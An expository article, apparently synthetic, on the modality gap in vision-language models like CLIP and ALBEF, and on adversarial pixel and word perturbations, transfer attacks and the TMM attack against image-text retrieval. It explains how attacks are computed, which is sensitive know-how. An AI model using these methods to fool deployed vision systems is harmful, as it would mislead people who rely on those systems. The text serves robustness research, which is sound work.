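# Adversarial attacks that exploit the modality gap in vision-language models

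## Vision-language models, the modality gap and transfer attacks

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images paired with texts. People use these models to search for images, label them, answer questions about them and caption them. Many of the models compare images and texts in a common space, and in 2022 researchers showed that the two occupy separate regions of it, a separation they named the modality gap. A modality is a type of input, such as image or text. Other researchers have shown that an imperceptible change to an image's pixels, or a single swapped word, can make vision-language models match an image with the wrong text. An attacker can also compute the change on one model and use it against another. Some of these attacks exploit differences between image and text, and papers on them often use the word "gap" too, though not always with the same meaning.

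### How a model scores an image against a caption

CLIP is the standard example of a dual-encoder model, which encodes image and text separately and then compares them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Linear maps convert both lists to vectors with the same number of dimensions, and the model scales each vector to length one. The scaled vector is the embedding of the image or text.

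Every embedding has length one, so all embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, and the dot product of any two equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is the only score used to compare an image with a text. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To classify a photograph, a user embeds phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog" and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's.

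Training works on batches of N pairs. Write x_i for the embedding of the i-th image, y_i for that of its caption, and τ for a positive number called the temperature. The contrastive loss from images to texts is

$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption among all N captions in the batch, so the loss falls as this probability rises. A second term does the same from texts to images, and the full loss is the average of the two. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs.

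The temperature determines how strongly a difference in cosine similarity affects a caption's probability. CLIP learns it during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01. If one caption's cosine similarity to an image is 0.05 higher than another's, it gets about 148 times the probability (e to the power of 5) at a temperature of 0.01, but only 1.05 times at a temperature of 1. Tiny differences in angle therefore strongly affect CLIP's training, which matters for the modality gap.

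A dual-encoder model reduces the image and the text to one vector each before comparing them, so it cannot compare individual words with individual parts of the image. A fusion model adds a stage that can. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, which has a 12-layer image encoder, a 6-layer text encoder and, on top of them, a 6-layer multimodal encoder. Each layer of the multimodal encoder applies cross-attention, which computes a weight for every image region for each word and mixes the regions into the word's vector in those proportions. The vector for "frisbee" can then draw mostly on the part of the photograph that contains the frisbee. The model uses the multimodal encoder's output to calculate a matching score, which is its estimate of the probability that the image and text belong together.

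ALBEF also trains its two separate encoders with a contrastive loss before fusion, which gives it its own 256-dimensional common space. TCL, another fusion model in most of the attack literature, has ALBEF's architecture but different training objectives. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) call fusion models "fused" and dual-encoder models "aligned", and attack papers usually use these terms.

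### The modality gap

One would expect contrastive training to lay each caption on top of its image. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that it does nothing of the sort. In CLIP, and in similar models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences, the two modalities fill two completely separate regions. They defined the modality gap as the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

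$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

For 5,000 image-caption pairs in CLIP, the mean image embedding and the mean caption embedding are 0.82 apart. Individual embeddings lie on a unit sphere, so no two can be more than 2 apart. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2(1 − cosine) (the paper gives this as the distance, without the square), and the average squared distance between matched pairs is at least the squared distance between the means. The average cosine between an image and its own caption in this sample is therefore at most 0.66. Retrieval still works because wrong captions are usually even further from the image.

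This geometric gap differs from the "modality discrepancy" described in the attack literature. *Transferable Multimodal Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) presents the attack TMM (Transferable MultiModal attack), which distinguishes two kinds of features. Modality-consistency features are shared by image and text, and the model's decision depends on them. Modality-discrepancy features belong to only one modality, and the decision depends little on them. In a photograph captioned "a dog on the grass", the dog appears in both image and text, while the colour of the fence behind it appears only in the image. That colour is a feature of one photograph, whereas the modality gap is a single vector for a whole model and data set. The gap exists even in a model with random weights, which has not learned any features.

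Liang and colleagues start their explanation from that last finding. They took 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained networks and computed the cosine between every two embeddings from the same network. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions would average close to zero, but the averages were 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51, and even the lowest single value in each network was positive. Each network therefore squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone. In an image network with random weights the average was 0.99, and the effect persisted when the inputs were pure noise, so neither training nor the data can be the source. The non-linear steps between layers appear to cause most of the effect. A small network without them showed little of it, while two layers with one common non-linearity reached 0.99.

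Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times with different random weights, and its embeddings formed a different cone each time. A dual-encoder model has two networks with independent random weights, so its image and text embeddings start out in different cones.

To see why training had not pulled the cones together, the same researchers shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other by hand and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap reduced the loss. They also trained two small models from scratch. In one, with ordinary initialisation, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. That is 57% of the final gap in the ordinary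 model, so initialisation and loss both contribute.

The loss can be low even when the gap remains, because the fraction in its formula compares one image's scores across many captions, and adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change the result. Each image only has to lie nearer to its own caption than to the others. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay et al., 2026) gives small examples in which the loss is practically zero although the image and caption embeddings stay apart. It also proves, under stated assumptions, that the size of the gap is related to robustness.

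Researchers still dispute how much of the modality gap comes from the contrastive loss alone. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a gap after training in an idealised set-up without the differences in initialisation and data that earlier work had held responsible, and proposes the name "contrastive gap". Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) provide the cleanest control in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, using only images. They gave two encoders with the same architecture and identical starting weights two randomly altered views of the same handwritten digit. The embeddings overlapped at the start, but at a temperature of 0.01 they separated as soon as training began. This shows that the loss can create a gap where there was none. However, the experiment is tiny (28-by-28-pixel digits, 48-dimensional embeddings) and cannot settle how much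 of CLIP's gap comes from initialisation.

Other researchers attribute the gap to an imbalance of information in the data, since a caption leaves out most of what its image contains and so fits many images. If they are right, the detail that TMM calls modality discrepancy would be one of the causes of the geometric gap. The two notions would still be distinct, because the digit experiment of Mager and colleagues produces a gap even though neither side has a kind of content that the other lacks. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists these and other explanations and notes that most of the supporting evidence consists of numerical examples on few data pairs. Chowers and colleagues say that a clear explanation "remains elusive".

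*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) points out that the distance between means differs from separability, which also depends on how the two clouds spread. Two flat clouds can be easy to tell apart even when their means are close. A smaller gap is also not a sign of a better model. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap shrank more or less steadily as either encoder grew, apart from a slight rise at the largest sizes, but accuracy on new tasks did not follow the same pattern.

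### Perturbing pixels and words

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a model err. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, state the usual formulation. Let F be the model, X the input, Y the correct output, L a loss that grows as the output gets worse, and δ the perturbation. An untargeted attack, which wants any wrong output, solves

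$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(X+\delta),\,Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

A targeted attack minimises the loss for one particular wrong output under the same constraint. The number ε is the perturbation budget. For images, the norm is usually the maximum norm, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. Attacks on vision-language models often use ε = 2/255. Image files commonly store each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change each value by at most two steps.

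The standard way to solve the problem for images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the loss. Every pixel then moves a small step α in its harmful direction, and any pixel that has left the budget goes back to its edge:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(x^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

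Here Π_ε is that last correction. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes ten steps of 0.5/255 each. Ten steps in one direction would add up to 5/255, so the correction is needed to keep the image within its limit.

Image-text matching has no fixed list of classes, so the loss L cannot be based on misclassification. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the pixel changes that move the image's embedding as far as possible from its original position, assuming that it will then no longer match its caption.

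Text can't be changed in such gradual steps, because no word lies halfway between "ladder" and "platform". The usual method is BERT-Attack, which ranks the words of a sentence by how strongly the output depends on them, uses the language model BERT to propose substitutes that fit the context, and keeps the substitute that most disrupts the output. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker seeks the altered caption x′ that maximises ‖E_t(x′) − E_t(x)‖, where E_t is the text encoder and x is the original caption. The attacker can typically replace only one word, choosing from ten candidates.

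The image and text budgets are hardly comparable. A photograph looks the same to any viewer after its pixel values shift by 2/255, but changing one word in a ten-word caption can make a true description false, and a model would then be correct to rank the caption lower. Zhang and colleagues intend the substitute words to preserve the meaning, but limiting the number of changed words does not guarantee this.

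### Retrieval, transfer and the attack success rate

Researchers mostly test these attacks on image-text retrieval. In text retrieval, the model gets an image and ranks all captions in a collection, while in image retrieval it gets a caption and ranks all images. Researchers measure performance by recall at k (R@1, R@5 or R@10), which is the percentage of searches with a correct item among the first one, five or ten results.

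The two dominant data sets are Flickr30K, which has 31,783 images with five captions each, and MSCOCO, which has 123,287 images with about five captions each. Papers generally report results on fixed test sets of 1,000 images for Flickr30K and 5,000 for MSCOCO. CLIP ranks candidates by cosine similarity alone. ALBEF and TCL use cosine similarity to make a shortlist, then rank it by the matching score, so an attack on them can succeed at either stage.

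The larger version of ALBEF, after further training on each data set, reached these figures on unaltered inputs, according to Li and colleagues:

| Data set and task | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, find the caption | 95.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Flickr30K, find the image | 85.6 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| MSCOCO, find the caption | 77.6 | 94.3 | 97.2 |
| MSCOCO, find the image | 60.7 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

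Finding the right image for a caption is harder than finding a right caption for an image, partly because each caption has only one correct image, while each image has five correct captions. R@1 is the easiest of the three measures to lower, because an attack only has to rank one wrong item above the correct ones.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model handled correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterward. Suppose ALBEF puts a correct caption first for 959 of the 1,000 Flickr30K test images, as in the table. If an attacker then perturbs the images and captions and 630 of those 959 searches fail, the attack success rate at R@1 is 630/959, or 65.69%. The rate excludes the 41 searches that failed before the attack.

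The example reproduces a figure that Lu and colleagues report for PGD and BERT-Attack together, which suggests that they divide by the number of searches that succeeded before the attack, although their written definition is imprecise. Zhang and colleagues seem to divide by all searches. Their text-retrieval rates for Flickr30K (48.70, 64.80, 66.40 and so on) are all whole tenths of a percent, as they would be with a denominator of 1,000. The difference is small when a model is nearly perfect before the attack, but large for image retrieval on MSCOCO. If ALBEF starts from an R@1 of 60.7%, a reported rate of 51% of all searches is about 84% of those that succeeded before the attack. This alone is reason to be careful when comparing rates from different papers.

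So far the attacker has had full access to the model under attack, which is called the white-box setting. An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model that they can inspect, then apply it to the target. The perturbation transfers if it fools the target. Lu and colleagues measured transfer with ALBEF as the surrogate. The figures are attack success rates in percent for text retrieval at R@1 on Flickr30K. One version of CLIP uses a vision transformer as its image encoder, and the other uses a convolutional network.

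| What the attacker changes | ALBEF (surrogate) | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only (PGD) | 52.45 | 3.06 | 8.96 | 10.34 |
| One word only (BERT-Attack) | 11.57 | 12.64 | 29.33 | 32.69 |
| Both, computed separately | 65.69 | 17.60 | 31.17 | 32.82 |

The pixel perturbation makes more than half of ALBEF's successful searches fail, but only 3% of TCL's. *Feedback-based Modal Mutual Search for Attacking Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) identifies differences between models' feature spaces as the obstacle to transfer, especially those between fusion and dual-encoder models. Transfer can also fail between models that share an architecture, as ALBEF and TCL do.

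The word substitution, by contrast, does more harm to both versions of CLIP than to the model on which the attacker computed it, probably because a wrong word in a caption is wrong for every model. The substitution alone achieves nearly all of the combined attack's success against CLIP (29.33 of 31.17 points for the transformer version, 32.69 of 32.82 for the other). A high transfer rate for an attack on both image and text may therefore come almost entirely from the text.

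## What the distance between image and text embeddings does to robustness

A wide modality gap makes it easier to change a model's answer by perturbing the candidates it searches, but the gap's width makes no difference when the query is perturbed instead. Both results follow from theorems that Chowers and colleagues published in March 2026 for models such as CLIP that answer a query with its nearest neighbour. The theorems assume that the gap is orthogonal to the differences among images and among captions, which contrastive training tends to produce.

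### Why the gap ends up at right angles to both modalities

During training, gradient descent moves each caption embedding under two opposing forces. With x for image embeddings and y for caption embeddings, as before, caption i moves in proportion to

$$(x_i-y_i)\;-\;\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{Q^{I}(k,i)+Q^{T}(k,i)}{2}\,(x_k-y_i)$$

Here Q^I(k,i) is the probability the model assigns to caption i when the query is image k, and Q^T(k,i) is the probability it assigns to image k when the query is caption i. The first term pulls the caption towards its own image. The second pushes it away from the images, most strongly from those the model currently matches with it.

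The balance between pull and push depends on S_i, the sum of Q^I(k,i) over all images k. For each image, the caption probabilities add up to 1, so S_i averages 1 over the captions. A caption with S_i above 1 gets too much total probability across the images.

The first theorem of Chowers and colleagues assumes that the images start in one tight cluster and the captions in another, much further apart than either cluster is wide. From any caption, all images then lie in nearly the same direction, which is that of the gap vector Δ = μ_x − μ_y, where μ_x and μ_y are the two means. The movement of the caption reduces to roughly (1 − S_i)Δ, and

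$$S_i \approx 1+\frac{2}{\tau}\,\Delta\cdot(y_i-\mu_y)$$

The captions closest to the images therefore have S_i above 1 and move away from them, while the furthest captions move closer. Since S_i averages 1, these movements cancel out over the whole cluster, which flattens in the direction of the gap without closing it.

The second theorem starts from a state in which all images share one coordinate along some direction, all captions share another, and every S_i equals 1, as does the corresponding sum for every image. The pull and the push along that direction then cancel exactly, so training can't change either coordinate. Training continues to align images with captions in all other directions. At the end, the same vector separates every image from its caption, and this vector is perpendicular to every difference between two images or between two captions.

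The narrow cones in which CLIP's embeddings start fit the first theorem's assumption. In 50 random initialisations, tested on 5,000 images and texts from Flickr30K, distances within a modality were much smaller than the distance between the two modalities. In the researchers' simulations, the condition on S_i held approximately late in training but not in the first steps. One simulation started with two perfectly flat modalities, and the gap closed completely because the early steps pushed points near the centre out of alignment. The gap also closed in simulations with a temperature of 1 or more. In trained models, the angle between the gap and the differences within each modality is close to 90 degrees, but not exactly 90.

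The theorems explain how an existing gap survives and why it has this direction, but they don't fully explain where it comes from. In the simulations, a gap that started at zero stayed at zero at every temperature, whereas Liang and colleagues saw one reopen in a real model after they had almost removed it at the start. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, also found a gap after starting without one. The difference may arise because the simulations move the vectors directly, while in a real model two networks must produce them from images and text.

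Schrodi and colleagues are among those who attribute the modality gap to an imbalance of information between images and captions. They concluded that this was the main cause after training small models on coloured digits, keeping the images the same but varying the captions to name between one and five attributes, such as thickness, size and colour. Chowers and colleagues object that an uninformative caption doesn't by itself produce a gap. They calculate that if two images have the same caption, the contrastive loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. But their calculation includes only one caption, so it can't rule out an effect in a batch of thousands.

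### Why noise on the candidates does more harm across a wide gap

Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the probability that a query keeps its nearest neighbour when random noise shifts the embeddings of the candidates. For an image x and two captions, y₁ and y₂, with y₁ nearer to the image, the safety margin is w·(x − μ_y), where w = y₁ − y₂ and μ_y is the midpoint between the captions. The image's nearest neighbour is y₁ as long as this margin is positive.

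Now add noise that is independent in every dimension, has variance σ² and leaves the midpoint in place. It changes w to w + η, and the answer survives if the margin is greater than −η·(x − μ_y). The theorem uses the variance of that noise term:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\eta\cdot(x-\mu_y)\big]=2\sigma^2\|x-\mu_y\|^2=2\sigma^2\big(\|\Delta\|^2+\|x-\mu_x\|^2\big)$$

The second equality follows from Pythagoras' theorem, which applies because the gap Δ is orthogonal to w. This orthogonality also means that widening the gap leaves the margin unchanged. However, the factor that multiplies the noise includes ‖Δ‖², so a wider gap amplifies the noise.

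Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.82 in CLIP and an average cosine of 0.47 between images, so ‖Δ‖² is about 0.67 and ‖x − μ_x‖² averages about 0.53. With these values, closing the gap completely would reduce the standard deviation of the noise term by roughly a third, which is a real but moderate improvement.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers makes the geometry visible. Put two captions at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and an image at (0.1, g), where g is the gap. The first caption is slightly closer, whatever the value of g. Next, lower the first caption's second coordinate by n and raise the second caption's by n. The difference between the captions is now (2, −2n), and its product with the image is 0.2 − 2ng. The answer flips when n reaches 0.1/g:

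| Gap g | Noise at which the answer flips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 |

When the gap is cut to a fifth of its size, the noise must be five times as large to change the answer. This noise runs along the gap, which is nearly the most damaging direction. An adversary who could choose any direction for the two opposite shifts would need shifts of length just under 0.10 for the wide gap and 0.45 for the narrow one.

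The example also shows the limits of the theorem. If the noise moves the captions along the first coordinate instead, the answer changes only once the two captions meet, and g has no effect. If the image moves rather than the captions, a shift of 0.1 to the left reaches the boundary, again regardless of g.

### Closing the gap without changing the ranking

Suppose a vector v is orthogonal to the difference between any two caption embeddings. Adding v to every caption embedding changes the squared distance from a given image embedding to each caption by the same amount, so the captions keep the same order by distance from that image. This is the third result that Chowers and colleagues need for their algorithm, which closes the gap after training without changing the model.

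For a task that retrieves captions, the algorithm first computes the gap vector Δ. It then finds the principal components of the caption embeddings, which are the directions in which captions differ from one another, and puts them in a matrix V. Removing from the gap everything that lies in those directions leaves

$$g' = \Delta - VV^{\top}\Delta$$

The last step adds g′ to every caption, which moves the captions towards the images. For image retrieval, the images and captions swap roles.

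The projection matters because the gap in a real model isn't exactly orthogonal. But the projection can also remove too much of Δ. If captions differ a little in almost every direction, g′ is far shorter than Δ and the shift closes little of the gap. The researchers therefore offer a looser version that ignores directions with little variance. This version can change rankings, but with one threshold setting it lowered accuracy on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and MSCOCO by less than 1%, while robustness rose by up to about 10%.

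The guarantee about rankings holds for every image, including one that an attacker has perturbed. If CLIP ranks the wrong caption first for that image, it will still do so after an exactly orthogonal shift. The algorithm therefore can't defend text retrieval against changed pixels, a conclusion that Chowers and colleagues don't draw. In image retrieval, however, the perturbed image is one of the candidates, and a narrower gap could help.

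### Tests with noise, quantisation and rephrasing

In their first tests, which follow the theorem closely, Chowers and colleagues added Gaussian noise to text embeddings, closed or widened the gap to varying degrees, and counted how often the nearest neighbour stayed the same over 100 samples of noise. The tasks were image classification and multiple-choice questions about images from the A-OKVQA data set. In every model and task, robustness rose as the gap narrowed and fell as it widened, while accuracy without noise stayed level. Other kinds of independent noise gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

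A more practical case is quantisation. Systems that store millions of embeddings often round the numbers to save space, and this can change which neighbour is nearest. The researchers divided the range from −3 to 3 into equal intervals and rounded image and text embeddings to them. Shifting the embeddings to close the gap before rounding made CLIP's answers considerably more stable. Rounding errors don't always average to zero, so the best shift was the one that minimised the gap after rounding.

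The third test alters the text. CLIP-like models can lose more than 6% of their accuracy when a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" is reworded without changing its meaning. For each A-OKVQA question, the researchers replaced the correct answer with another accepted answer and drew three new wrong answers at random. Accuracy on the altered questions rose markedly as the gap closed.

This last result is better than the theory predicts. Over 400 alternative phrasings tested on ImageNet produced changes in the embeddings that were almost completely correlated across dimensions and had almost no component along the gap. A shift can only affect the order of two captions if they differ along the direction of the shift, so closing the gap should do almost nothing against such noise. Swapping whole answers, as in the accuracy test, is a bigger change than swapping a prefix and may leave larger differences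 along the gap, but the theorems don't establish whether this explains the result.

None of these tests uses an optimised attack on pixels. Gaussian noise and rounding errors point in random directions, most of which are harmless in a space with hundreds of dimensions, while an attacker computes a harmful direction. The noise in these experiments is also added directly to the embeddings or the text, whereas pixel changes pass through the image encoder. Closing the gap after encoding does not change that encoder's sensitivity.

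### An image can find its caption while the caption no longer finds the image

So far the gap has been the same for all images. An attacker can also push a single image further from the text region. The following numbers are a constructed illustration, not measurements. All four vectors have length one:

| | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Caption A | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Caption B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Image A | (0.6, 0, −0.8) |
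| Image B | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |

A gap of 1.6 along the third coordinate separates the image embeddings from the text embeddings. This gap is orthogonal to every difference between embeddings of the same modality. Each matched pair has a cosine similarity of −0.28 and each mismatched pair has one of −0.64, so all four searches return the correct match.

Changing image A's third coordinate from −0.8 to −3.2 and scaling the vector back to length one gives about (0.184, 0, −0.983). Its cosine with caption A falls to −0.676 and with caption B to −0.786. A search with image A still returns caption A, because both scores dropped but stayed in the same order. But a search with caption A now returns the unchanged image B, whose cosine of −0.64 is higher than image A's −0.676.

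The results differ because the push affects every score in the comparison when image A is the query, but only one score when image A is a candidate. If the attacker had pushed both images equally, all four searches would still succeed.

Widening the gap for one image therefore harms image retrieval but not text retrieval, at least if the gap is exactly orthogonal. TMM's orthogonality loss pushes image and text representations apart. To the extent that this loss moves an image along the gap, it can cause errors only when the image is a candidate for retrieval. To make an image retrieve the wrong caption, an attack has to move the image's embedding in a direction along which captions differ.

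### The effect depends on how a system uses the embeddings

*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (September 2026) is the most detailed test of whether the same change to the gap helps some uses and harms others. It covers five versions of CLIP and SigLIP (a dual-encoder model from Google) and finds that the gap is close to one-dimensional. In 23 combinations of model and data set, a single direction accounts for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding.

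The experiments compare four operations that other papers all describe as removing the gap. The first subtracts each modality's average coordinate along the main direction. The second deletes each embedding's coordinate along that direction. The third does the same and then rescales the embedding to length one. The fourth subtracts the modality's whole mean and then rescales to length one. The tasks are classification, retrieval between images and captions, and mixed retrieval, in which images and texts compete in a single index. Mean recall is the average of R@1, R@5 and R@10. NDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the first ten results.

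| Operation | Classification accuracy (points) | Ordinary retrieval, mean recall (points) | Mixed retrieval, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract average coordinate | −2.06 | −6.9 | +0.132 |
| Delete coordinate | −2.13 | −7.1 | +0.135 |
| Delete coordinate, rescale | −9.14 | −14.3 | +0.122 |
| Subtract whole mean, rescale | +2.47 | −1.4 | +0.169 |

All four operations improve mixed retrieval but harm ordinary retrieval. The gap is a defect in a mixed index because an image query ranks almost any other image above the caption that describes it. In a larger set of 48 mixed-retrieval tests, removing the main direction raised NDCG@10 from 0.0002 to 0.2160, while removing a random direction did not help.

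The loss in ordinary retrieval has the same cause as the failed search in the constructed example. Once the coordinate is removed, a query q and a candidate c have lengths N_q and N_c, and rescaling divides their score by both. Only N_c varies between candidates, so only N_c can change their order. The paper checks this by multiplying each score by a power of N_c, with the exponent derived from the geometry. Mean recall had fallen from 0.8506 to 0.7073, and the correction raised it to 0.8441, recovering 95.4% of the loss.

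The losses in classification look like a contradiction of Chowers and colleagues, who close the gap at no cost. The formula in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* resolves most of it. Let v be the main direction and b the images' average coordinate along it. Subtracting bv from an image x changes its score with caption y_c to

$$(x-bv)\cdot y_c = x\cdot y_c - b\,(v\cdot y_c)$$

If all captions have the same coordinate v·y_c, the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount and changes no predictions. This is the orthogonality that Chowers and colleagues assume. In the models tested, the assumption was far enough from true that the subtraction changed 27.07% of predictions. Of all images, 7.82% went from right to wrong and 5.76% from wrong to right. The algorithm therefore needs its projection step, because approximate orthogonality isn't enough in practice.

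The evidence supports the claim that the consequences depend on which scores the change affects. It doesn't directly confirm the claim about attacks, since the experiments remove the gap instead of widening it and measure accuracy on unaltered inputs. Predictions for a model outside the original set were right about the sign of 10 of 12 effects but mostly wrong about their size. The account also covers only dual-encoder models. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) studies a separation of image and text inside PaliGemma, a model that generates text, and results about nearest neighbours don't apply to such models.

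### Whether the gap matters at all

The first attempts to measure the gap's effect on accuracy gave small and inconsistent results. Liang and colleagues reused the shift from their study of the loss, this time in both directions, and looked for the gap that gave the highest accuracy on each of five data sets. A larger gap was best for three of them and a smaller one for two. The largest gain was on satellite images, from 54.10% to 56.45%, and the others were less than one percentage point. Because they picked the best gap for each data set, accuracy could hardly have fallen. Chowers and colleagues also found no consistent effect when they shifted captions along the gap without the projection step.

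A larger gap can be useful. When Liang and colleagues widened it from 0.82 to 0.97, CLIP assigned offensive labels, such as "criminal", to a smaller share of face photographs in all seven ethnic groups in the data. The share fell from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces, for instance, and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces. Accuracy on the task hardly changed. When the gap was too large, however, the model labeled more people as animals.

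Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 trained models and found that those with a larger gap performed slightly better. Model size and training data were more strongly related to performance, so this doesn't show that the gap helps. But among models trained on the same data, a smaller gap went with better performance in seven of ten comparisons using their own measure of the gap, and in six of ten using the distance between means. They concluded that the gap is "a problem worth fighting".

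Their figures are weak evidence. Each comparison includes only 7 to 20 models, and just five of the twenty correlations are statistically significant, with three favouring a smaller gap and two a larger one. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the gap "does not limit performance of pre-trained contrastive VLMs".

The experiment behind that second statement agrees with the theory of Chowers and colleagues. For each concept, such as "green", Schrodi and colleagues averaged text embeddings to get one direction and image embeddings to get another. In CLIP, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.388 on a data set of objects with attributes. Shifting the text directions by the gap vector raised this to 0.858 but left the rankings almost unchanged, with accuracy in recognising attributes going from 19.74% to 19.70%.

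Accuracy on clean inputs is thus a poor guide to whether the gap matters for attacks. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this directly in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*. They optimised single images to match many captions, so that each image would outrank real photographs in a text search. They reasoned that the gap keeps every photograph some distance from its caption, which leaves room for an artificial image to come closer.

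As a countermeasure, they moved the means of CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, closing half the gap. The figures below are the percentage of real photographs from 25 ImageNet classes that the fooling image outranked. For the last column, they optimised a new image against the shifted model.

| How they made the image | Original model | Shifted model, same image | Shifted model, new image |
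|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from random pixels | 99.92 | 3.20 | 63.20 |
| Search without gradients | 97.92 | 1.28 | 38.64 |
| PGD from a photograph | 99.76 | 1.92 | 44.64 |

The effects in the middle column are large, but they are weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker, who would optimise against the model actually in use. The last column is the fairer test, and narrowing the gap still removes between a third and three fifths of the attack's effect there. This fits the theory, since the fooling image is a candidate in these searches and not the query. Shifting the embeddings by the same distance in an unrelated direction would show how much of the improvement comes from narrowing the gap and how much from disturbing the embeddings in any way.

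These images are also altered much more crudely than those in most attacks on vision-language models. The PGD version changes pixel values by up to 15 steps out of 255, and budgets of 10/255 or less gave poor results. None of these studies has measured whether a narrower gap protects a model at the usual budget of 2/255.

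## How the TMM attack works

In a TMM attack, the attacker uses a surrogate model to alter an image and its caption together, then uses the altered pair against other models. The attack has two components. Attention-directed feature perturbation disturbs modality-consistency features, which the image and caption share. Orthogonal-guided feature heterogenization adds modality-discrepancy features, which belong to only one of them. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that disturbing the shared features makes the attack transfer, and that adding the discrepancy features makes it stronger.

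Whether a feature is shared depends on the caption. A colour, for example, is shared only if the caption mentions it, as in "a dog by a white fence". Reader's notes in Chinese on the paper by Wang and colleagues list colour and shape as typical shared features, and grammar and pixel intensity as features of one modality only.

### What earlier attacks left unused

Two earlier attacks, Co-Attack (Zhang et al.) and Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA, Lu et al.), also change both image and text. Wang and colleagues object that Co-Attack, designed for the white-box setting, shifts the overall distribution of features without regard to how the two modalities differ. SGA aims at transfer, but in their view it considers only the similarity between sets of images and texts and makes too little use of the interaction between the modalities. They add that existing transfer techniques for a single modality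 may not improve such attacks and may even make them worse.

TMM concentrates on the content that an image and its caption share, on the assumption that other models need the same content to match the two. An attack that simply moves the image's embedding as far as possible from the caption's may instead use its perturbation budget on details that only the surrogate model responds to, because every kind of movement counts equally toward its objective. It will then work well on the surrogate but fail on other models.

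In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) similarly criticise Co-Attack and SGA for exploiting the connection between image and text only by maximising the distance between their features. However, they also attribute SGA's better transfer to the guidance that each modality gives the other, so SGA does not neglect the connection entirely.

### Finding the decisive words and regions

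TMM begins with the cross-attention inside the surrogate. The standard formula, which Fang and colleagues also use in an attack of their own, is

$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In ALBEF, Q holds one query vector for each word, while K and V hold a key vector and a value vector for each image region. The number d is the length of a query or key vector. The dot product of a word's query with a region's key is high when the two match. The softmax turns a word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the word takes in the regions' values in those proportions. If "dog" scores 2 (after the division by √d) with the region that contains the dog and 0 with each of two other regions, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

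TMM derives attention scores for the text and the image from these weights, and treats the words and regions with high scores as carrying the modality-consistency features. Regions are easy to rank because a region that many words attend to receives a lot of weight. Words are harder to rank because every word distributes the same total weight, though a word like "the" spreads it more evenly than "dog" does. Ranking words therefore requires another quantity, such as how concentrated a word's weights are or how much the model's final output depends on that word.

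The abstract justifies using cross-attention on the grounds that it is common in vision-language models and can represent features that stay consistent across models. This justification holds only if high attention marks the content a model's decision depends on and different models attend to roughly the same content.

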